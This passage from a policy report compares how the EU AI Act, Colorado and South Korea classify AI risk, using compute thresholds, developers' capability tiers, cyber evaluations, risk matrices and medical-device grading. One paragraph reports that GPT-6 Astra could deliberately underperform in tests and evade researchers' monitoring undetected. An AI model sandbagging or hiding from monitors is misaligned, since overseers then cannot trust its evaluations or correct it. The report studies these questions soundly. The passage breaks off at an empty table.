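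This reading prevents a provider from escaping the high tier by being vague. Taken literally, though, it could make many popular office assistants high-risk merely because their makers advertise them for all kinds of work. Providers will presumably add clear exclusions to every document. That would settle the classification, but it wouldn't necessarily stop customers from using the assistant to rank CVs.

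Under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This rule is easy to apply to a firm that adapts a chatbot and sells it as a recruitment tool, but harder to apply to a manager who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot.

### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies to systems that might mislead people about whether they are dealing with a machine. Chatbot providers generally have to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video have to mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity has to disclose that it is artificial. Providers of spam filters and spelling checkers usually have no such duties.

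### The four uses under the Act

**(a) Insurance letters.** The office's writing tool matches nothing in Article 5 or Annex I. Annex III covers insurance only where a system assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The tool only drafts letters, so it is not high-risk. The duty to mark generated text falls on its provider. The tool would become high-risk if the provider added a feature that suggested premiums for life insurance customers, but not if the feature did so only for car insurance.

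**(b) Hospital triage.** This system is high-risk under either the product rules or Annex III. The product rules apply if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If it only ranks emergency patients and makes no clinical assessment, it may not be a medical device, but Annex III lists emergency patient triage. The exceptions to Annex III don't apply, because ranking patients is more than a procedural task and judging people's health from their data is profiling.

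**(c) Warehouse robot.** The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the machine. That system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The model that directs the pallets is meant for automation, so its position resembles that of the boiler software. It counts as a safety component if a wrong instruction could drive the robot into someone, but may not if an independent sensor would stop the robot first. The model's tier also depends on whether machinery law requires an outside assessment of this robot, and most of the duties would now come from that law too. The system would also fall in the high tier, under the employment heading in Annex III, if it assigned tasks to staff according to how fast each of them worked.

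**(d) Protein design.** If the laboratory built its software solely for research and uses it only for that, the Act's rules for systems don't apply to the software. If the laboratory sold the software to drug companies, the research exclusion might no longer apply, but the software would still match no use in Annex III. The Commission could hardly add such a use, because none of the annex's eight areas covers biological design.

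The Act therefore regulates the use with the worst possible outcome most lightly. This is partly deliberate, because the EU did not want to regulate research, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model a system is built on. But those rules offer little protection if the model is small and specialized.

### Colorado: decisions about people

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first US law to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the high-risk class. It instead regulates automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. In May a lawsuit by the AI company xAI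 threatened to delay the new law, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave its starting date as 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for or pay in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. Housing is the clearest addition, since the EU's list doesn't name it. Software that screens tenants for a private landlord is therefore covered in Colorado but perhaps not in Europe. Colorado also includes insurance in general. However, it has no category for dangerous products, power grids or police work, so a warehouse robot wouldn't meet the definition just because it could crush someone.

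The two laws also differ in what brings a system into the class. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a tool if somebody uses it to materially influence such a decision. A manager who ranks job applicants with a general chatbot has probably made it a covered tool for that decision, even if its developer never mentioned hiring. Colorado's approach follows actual use more closely, but a developer can't always know in advance whether its product is covered.

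The phrase "material influence" limits the scope of Colorado's law much as the exceptions limit the EU's. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, incidental, trivial or clerical uses don't count, so the insurance office could keep using AI to draft letters about decisions that staff have already made. Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about when a tool has material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to narrow that presumption to the standard in the statute.

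Privacy campaigners have the opposite complaint. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use these tools, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Holland & Knight also reports new protections for makers of medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An FDA-regulated triage tool could therefore be high-risk in Europe and get special treatment in Colorado.

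### South Korea: high-impact uses and a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the European model. Its main class is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and are used in a listed area. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and public services. One entry covers decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as those on hiring and loans, so it can cover uses that the legislature didn't name. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean law has no class of banned systems.

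A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm, while a European provider that relies on an exception decides for itself, and an inspector may later disagree.

The lists compare as follows:

| Use | EU high-risk class | South Korea's high-impact class | Colorado's covered tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private housing | Not named | Not named | Yes |
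| Insurance | Life and health only | Not named | Yes, in general |
| Education | All levels | Assessment of pupils up to secondary school | Access to education |
| Water and electricity | Safety components | Yes | No |
| Nuclear facilities | Not named | Yes | No |
| Asylum, courts and elections | Yes | Not named | Not named |

None of the three lists mentions biological design. The Korean law comes closest to covering it, because it also regulates a second class of AI regardless of use. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by decree, and meets further criteria on how advanced and risky it is. If the general-purpose model in the protein laboratory were trained with that much computation, its developer could have these duties however the laboratory used it.

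## Classifying models by computing power and capability

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how a customer uses the model. These rules classify models mainly by training compute, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. California and New York use the same measure. The companies that build the most capable models classify them mostly by what they can do in tests, and the EU now asks developers to do that as well.

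### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes during training. Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are words and pieces of words.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. To guess the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards from the error in the guess to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

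Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 63% of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for its stricter class of models. The developer would reach the threshold by training a model of about 111 billion parameters on the same text, or the 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens.

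The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the model processes each token, so the developer should count only the parameters in use.

Under recital 111 of the AI Act, the total also includes any computing outside the main training run that is meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating artificial training data. The developer in the example can use another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this work before the model crosses the threshold.

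### The thresholds in law

| Training compute | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the model also produces certain kinds of output |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Makes the model a "frontier model" |

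The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either produce language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. They exclude models that meet both conditions but can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and can exceptionally include a model that doesn't meet them if it is versatile enough. The compute threshold is low enough that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it with only about 1.1 billion parameters, and a phone can run a model of that size. A model that outputs only protein sequences would normally stay outside the class however much computing went into it, because it produces neither language nor images or video.

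The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could arise from the most capable models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

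The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, kinds of input and output, and number of users, among other criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore move into the stricter class without further training if enough companies adopted it.

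It is less clear what a provider must prove to get out of the systemic-risk class. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the class but not sufficient, because otherwise a model with near-perfect safeguards would belong in it just for being advanced. They point to the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market and harm that can spread at scale to products built on the model. On that reading, a provider could try to rebut the presumption with evidence about its safeguards as well as poor results on capability tests.

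SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and other modifications toward the total. The RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure, as do South Korea and the proposed FRONTIER Act. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

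### Where compute misleads

Training compute measures an input to a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. If a model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and better methods halve the compute needed a year later, an equally capable model takes only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts it below the EU's threshold and outside the presumption. According to Hacker and colleagues, such progress challenged the threshold before the rules had been properly put into practice, and the figure was already being considered for revision. The Commission can change it without a new law, but would have to keep doing so as methods improve.

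Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the answers takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold, but the small model may have learned much of what made the large one risky.

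Recital 111 covers the computing used to generate training data but doesn't mention the computing used to train the model that generates it. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

A model can also perform better if it computes for longer when answering. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a thousand tokens. Reasoning through a million tokens before it answers takes a thousand times as much, and none of that computation counts as training. OpenAI's o1-mini relied on this technique.

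Specialised models fall below general computing thresholds because a model of viral genomes, for example, needs far less computing power than a chatbot. The US government once had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one, but it has since withdrawn both.

The harm a model does depends on where people use it. Hacker and colleagues worry that a compute threshold will miss small AI systems embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few people rely on. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, which imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a user threshold can also miss important models, since a protein design tool with fifty users could matter more than a popular chatbot.

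### The moving target

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues say this definition creates a "moving target problem". As better models come out, an older model may lose its classification because it is no longer among the most advanced, even though it is as dangerous as before and people use it in the same way. If progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which are "most advanced".

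Suppose a model released in 2025 could give a biology student real help with a dangerous procedure, and that by 2028 every leading model could give better help. The 2025 model would be several generations behind, but it would still be as useful to the student as when it was released.

This criticism concerns the definition rather than the compute figure. Since the 10²⁵ threshold is fixed, the old model stays above it and the presumption still applies. But its provider could try to rebut the presumption by showing how far the model has fallen behind. The Commission would also find it harder to designate an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

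How much this matters depends on what "specific" means. If it meant a kind of danger that only the most advanced models pose, hardly anything would qualify, because older models can already support cyberattacks and disinformation. Hacker and colleagues conclude that it more likely refers to the level of danger. Help with biological weapons would then count as a systemic risk if the most advanced models provided significantly more of it than older models do. Even a high risk would not count if older models posed it equally. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader reading but think the Act's wording and the Commission's guidelines rule it out.

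Their counterexample is "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, which has caused severe harm with image models well behind the frontier. The EU's 2026 ban on systems that make such pictures deals with that harm without relying on the definition of systemic risk.

The Act treats the models that pose systemic risk and the models subject to extra duties as the same group. The proposed remedy is to define the two groups separately. A legislature may have good reasons to impose extra duties on only some of the models that pose systemic risk, such as sparing small firms, giving everyone a clear rule, or concentrating inspectors on the most likely sources of harm. It could then set a cut-off based on training compute, test results, release date or company size, and state openly that the choice is a practical one. This would change little for developers above the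 cut-off, but nobody could assume that a model below it had been found safe.

### Why lawmakers still use compute

The main argument for using compute is that developers know the figure early and can measure it cheaply. The Future Society, a policy organisation, made this case in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a proposal issued during the negotiations over the AI Act. Compute is a major cost, so developers have to plan for it and already have the figure in their records. The proposal treated a model's versatility as the real criterion and compute as a stand-in until there was a better measure. It put about ten providers in its top class at the time and more than 400 in its lowest, so most of the industry would have avoided the strictest requirements.

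An inspector can also check a developer's figure against its hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A computing threshold is easier to verify than any test of capability, because a company that rented those chips for a month would find it hard to claim that its model was far below the threshold.

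These advantages make compute useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to run some tests and argue that the model is safe, which a company with that much hardware can afford. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because that model may never be examined. The Commission's power to designate models helps only if someone notices the model and alerts the Commission.

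### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For models with systemic risk, the Code calls for tiers based on capability, which subdivide the class that the compute threshold creates.

The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the provider must define its own measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. It may add other factors, such as how readily the model behaves harmfully. The provider must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

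The last condition requires the provider to describe a higher level of danger before it has a model at that level. Otherwise, the provider could wait for its test results and then set the threshold just above them. The condition doesn't entirely remove that temptation, because the provider still decides how much more dangerous a model must be to reach the next tier.

Hacker and colleagues object that the four risks are mostly the traditional concerns of AI safety researchers and omit others, such as discrimination. If the shared model led the hospital's triage tool to underrate the pain of one group of patients, and other hospitals used the same model, the harm could be very widespread without fitting any of the four. Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether they will do so in practice.

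### Developers' own capability levels

The largest developers had defined capability levels before the Code existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two levels in each area. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at "Critical" could open up unprecedented ones.

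Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. Google defines each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities it would need to cause it. In April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas for risks that are significant but less than severe.

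All three companies have levels for biological and chemical weapons. The last column below shows where some of their models stood in the first half of 2026, according to *BioTIER*.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | Position of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats | Critical: helps experts develop dangerous new threats | GPT-5.5: High |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of weapon | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Claude Opus 4.8: safeguards for the lower level apply; higher level not reached |
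| Google DeepMind | Tracked: significant risk | Critical: heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards | Gemini 3.1 Pro: below Critical |

OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds, separating models that could help novices make known weapons from those that could help experts make new ones. Google's labels don't match theirs. "Critical" is the top level in both OpenAI's and Google's schemes, but a model might reach one before the other. From the labels alone, an outsider can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was less capable than GPT-5.5 in biology, was held to a higher threshold, or took different tests. A regulator that let each company define its own tiers would have the same trouble comparing models.

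Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much detail a usable definition needs. Its higher level concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this level if it lets a well-resourced team do work for which the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, and there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world. Even with this detail, two assessors could disagree about whether a model replaces a specialist, because nobody can ethically run the full experiment.

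In one footnote, "otherwise" means, for instance, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the moving-target problem. If assessors instead compared each new model with the one before it, every model might add only a little help and none would cross the line, even if the total were enormous. The EU could similarly measure high-impact capabilities against the models of a given year.

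Google's levels don't depend on what its competitors release, but when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it takes into account what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if a similar model with few safeguards is already on the market, its own release probably adds little risk. That may well be true of each release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. A law could prevent this by requiring the same safeguards for every model in a tier.

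Companies can also change their own thresholds. In May 2026, three months after rewriting its whole policy, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to better reflect the threat. Definitions in this field often need revising, but a regulator that attached legal duties to a company's own thresholds would have to decide whether each revision automatically changed those duties.

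### From test results to a tier

Placing a model at a level takes a lot of judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Google first runs "early warning" tests, with an alert threshold set below each critical level so that it has time to react before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and sometimes outside experts examine how close it is to the critical level. They may then add safeguards, or conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and adjust the alert threshold.

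A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have given the model the right tools or enough time. Google therefore tries to test its models with the extra software and computing power that people are likely to use with them. This also covers some of what a training-compute threshold leaves out.

A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model could do so undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. OpenAI saw such evasion mostly when it asked for it, and found the model better overall than its predecessor at respecting restrictions. Still, a developer whose model falls just short of a threshold now has to show that the result reflects the model's real ability.

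OpenAI's decision on the same model shows how evidence can build up. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High" in cybersecurity. It announced first that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, then gathered more evidence and confirmed the higher rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
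- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Part of the evidence was a perfect score on a public benchmark. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from more recent flaws. The model again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score is also of limited use for setting tiers, because it can't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test.

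Independent evidence followed on 1 December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In earlier networks of this kind, the institute had deliberately left a way in. This time it left none, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

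| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results mainly concern OpenAI's second condition, since the models broke into a well-protected network without human help. They also matched OpenAI's ratings, as the "High" model failed every time and the "Critical" models succeeded every time. Training compute would probably not have separated the models this way, because all three are presumably far above 10²⁵ FLOP.

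These results are strong evidence for the tier, but they don't measure how often the model would succeed against real companies. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, while OpenAI's definition refers to well-protected targets in general. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders might well have stopped some of the attacks.

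The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore don't reflect performance in public use. This is the right way to set a capability tier, because the tier should determine which safeguards a model needs, so the test should measure the danger without them. But the tier is then a poor guide to the risk from the finished product. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its rules on cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. The model in the higher tier was harder to misuse, although the requests it failed to refuse could do more damage.

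Evidence about a model's capabilities also tends to be published after its release. The institute published its findings almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before release but reported the results only afterwards.

Models also soon pass difficult tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. The institute then spent five months building another test, Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time they tried. The institute's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. Regulators can still use Zero Energy to compare the speed and cost of models that solve it, but they would need a harder test to define a higher tier.

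OpenAI has a similar problem because "Critical" is the highest level in its published framework. The Code of Practice requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to define a higher tier for cyberattacks and explain how it would recognise a model at that tier.

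## Grading severity and likelihood: methods and medical examples

Capability tests show what a model can do. To assign the model to a tier, a regulator must also judge how severe the resulting harm would be and how often it would happen.

### Expected harm

The simplest method multiplies the two judgements:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

The triage tool in the earlier example ranks a patient with a heart attack too low ten times a year, across the hospital group's half a million visits. If one in five of those patients dies because of the delay, the expected harm is two deaths a year. The regulator can compare this figure with the record of nurses working without the tool, or with that of a rival product.

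Now suppose a protein design tool has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills two million people. The expected harm is again two deaths a year, so a scheme based on expected harm alone would put both tools in the same tier. But the hospital can investigate its first few errors and have the tool fixed, while there is no such opportunity with an epidemic. People may also reasonably care more about preventing one enormous disaster than the same number of deaths spread over a very long time.

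The probability is a bigger problem, because nobody has the records to calculate it. If it could be anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million, the expected harm is between 200 deaths a year and one death every fifty years. A regulator could use that range to justify almost any tier. It makes more sense to grade this kind of risk mainly by severity, and to leave the developer to show that the likelihood is low.

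### Risk matrices and their faults

Many organisations avoid multiplying uncertain numbers by using a risk matrix. The assessor chooses a band for likelihood and a band for severity, then reads the rating from the table:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Medium | High | High |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low likelihood** | Low | Low | Medium |

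Matrices are quick to fill in and easy to explain to a minister. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that they can rank risks in the wrong order. To see how, put likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and cut each scale at one third and two thirds:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Cell | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.34 | 0.34 | Medium-medium | Medium | 0.12 |
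| Hazard B | 0.32 | 0.66 | Low-medium | Low | 0.21 |

Hazard A gets the higher rating, although hazard B has nearly twice the expected harm. A is barely inside the medium bands for severity and likelihood. B is just below the medium band for likelihood, and being near the top of the medium band for severity doesn't raise its rating.

Each cell also covers a wide range of risk. Expected harm in the medium-medium cell runs from 0.11 to 0.44, so two hazards can share a rating when one is four times worse. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The matrix is therefore a poor guide to spending, since a regulator with money to reduce only one of two "medium" risks can't tell from the rating which to choose.

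Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Cox calls them "worse than useless" in some of these cases, and the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking would then do better than the matrix. A two-by-two matrix that divides both likelihood and severity at one half shows why. Suppose the likelihood and severity of each hazard add up to 0.75. Hazards with either value above one half are rated medium and have an expected harm (likelihood times severity) below 0.125, while the rest are rated low and have an expected harm of at least 0.125. Every hazard rated low is therefore at least as bad as every hazard rated medium.

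Real hazards won't fit this pattern exactly, but it is common, and AI uses seem to follow it. The insurance office's letter tool often makes trivial mistakes, while the worst outcome in protein design is extremely rare and severe.

Finally, someone has to decide what "medium" means. Cox warns that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk, and that nobody can objectively assign a severity band when the consequences are uncertain. Cox still accepts matrices if they are used with caution and the judgements behind them are explained, but *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with measured values and probability distributions. That would suit the warehouse robot. For protein design, the distribution would be about as wide as the range above, so it would convey the uncertainty better than the word "low" but wouldn't settle the tier.

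An easier improvement is to attach numbers to the bands. Britain's National Risk Register does this for likelihood, using five bands, each covering probabilities five times higher than the one below. Its impact scale still only ranks outcomes.

### Medical software: the patient's condition and the role of the information

Medical regulators have graded software for over a decade, largely without estimating how often it fails. An international scheme from IMDRF (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, asks how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's information is for:

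| Role of the information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. Information "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" management if it presents options or collected data but does not trigger near-term action.

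The scheme names triage as an example of driving management, so the hospital's tool belongs in the middle row. Its category then depends on the patients:

- If the tool ranks emergency patients, some of whom will die without prompt treatment, the condition is critical and the tool is in category III.
- If it sorts patients whose illness is serious but develops slowly enough for a doctor to notice a bad recommendation, it is in category II.
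- If it sorts people with minor complaints, it is in category I.

A tool sold for all three groups gets the highest category, III. A tool for serious conditions also moves from II to III if members of the public use it without help from specialists, because they are less likely than specialists to notice a mistake.

How the software's information is used can matter as much as the disease. In the scheme's examples, software that identifies a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what a clinician already knows, is in category III.

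The scheme is hard to apply consistently, as one of its own examples shows. Software that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients is placed in category II, as an aid in treating a serious condition. But the patients are presumably lay users, and the rule for unsupported lay users would put the software in category III. Category II is correct only if the patients count as having professional support, which the description doesn't mention.

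The table does not include the error rate, so a triage tool that misranks one emergency patient in a hundred gets the same category as one that misranks one in fifty thousand. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) cautions that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1, then estimating the chance of harm from other factors where possible.

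The manufacturer assumes that the triage tool will misrank a patient and considers what happens next. Suppose a nurse checks every ranking and catches nine in ten errors, and one in five patients with an uncaught error dies. The chance of death given an error is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the software sends patients to the waiting room by itself, nobody catches the errors and the chance is 20%. This method accounts for the nurse's checks but not for how often the tool makes errors. The regulator has to credit the manufacturer for a more accurate tool later, when it looks at the test results.

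The 2025 document also distinguishes software that acts alone from software that acts alone only in some cases, such as a program that filters out normal scans and shows a clinician the abnormal ones. A clinician who sees only the abnormal scans can't catch a cancer that the program has wrongly filtered out. The 2014 table doesn't make this distinction, and IMDRF now doubts that completely rigid categories are always possible or useful.

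### Device classes and the FDA's framework for drug development

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. Class I devices are usually exempt from formal testing. Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial.

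For AI, these classes barely distinguish one product from another. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. All were recorded as class II, and 668 had gone through 510(k) clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the number of devices has since grown to 1,357. Because class II contains nearly all of them, it has the same fault as Cox's wide cells, grouping software that cleans up a scan with software that looks for strokes.

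The FDA grades AI differently when a drug company uses it to produce evidence. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI output that supports a regulatory decision about a drug, and starts from the model's "context of use", according to Craven's *AI in drug development* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* describes a seven-step process for deciding whether the output is credible. The company states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, then grades the "model risk". Next it plans tests that match the risk, runs them and documents the results. The last step is to decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

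Model risk combines two factors:

- **Model influence** is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how bad the result would be if the decision were wrong.

Suppose a new drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company uses AI to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose. If the AI alone decides, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model works. If doctors also run a blood test on every participant, the model's influence falls but the consequence of a wrong decision stays the same. The company can therefore lower the model risk either by improving the model or by collecting other evidence.

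The two factors closely resemble those in IMDRF's table, and again neither is the failure rate. The FDA's version handles likelihood better because the grade determines how much proof of performance the company must provide. The draft guidance would not help with the protein laboratory, since it excludes drug discovery, the stage at which researchers look for new molecules.

### Do the classes track harm?

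If a classification works, products in the higher classes should cause more harm when they fail. Recalls offer a rough check. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 US devices of all kinds that came to market between 2008 and 2017, and counted recalls until the end of 2019. They compared the two routes to market, which largely correspond to classes II and III:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
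|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious kind of danger | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 7.3 times the hazard of the most serious kind of recall. This is reasonable evidence that the classes separate more dangerous products from less dangerous ones. But closer monitoring may explain part of the gap, because the FDA more often requires follow-up studies of high-risk devices, and those studies reveal faults.

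But about 97% of all recalls involved 510(k) devices, because there were so many of them. A regulator that watched only the top class would have missed nearly all the recalls.

The studies of AI devices can't repeat this comparison, because almost every AI device is in class II. They can look for differences within the class. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall records. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, added reports of malfunctions and safety notices from 18 European countries, and modelled the time until a recall. The results, together with those of Lin and colleagues, are:

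| Study | AI devices | Recalled | Devices more likely to be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
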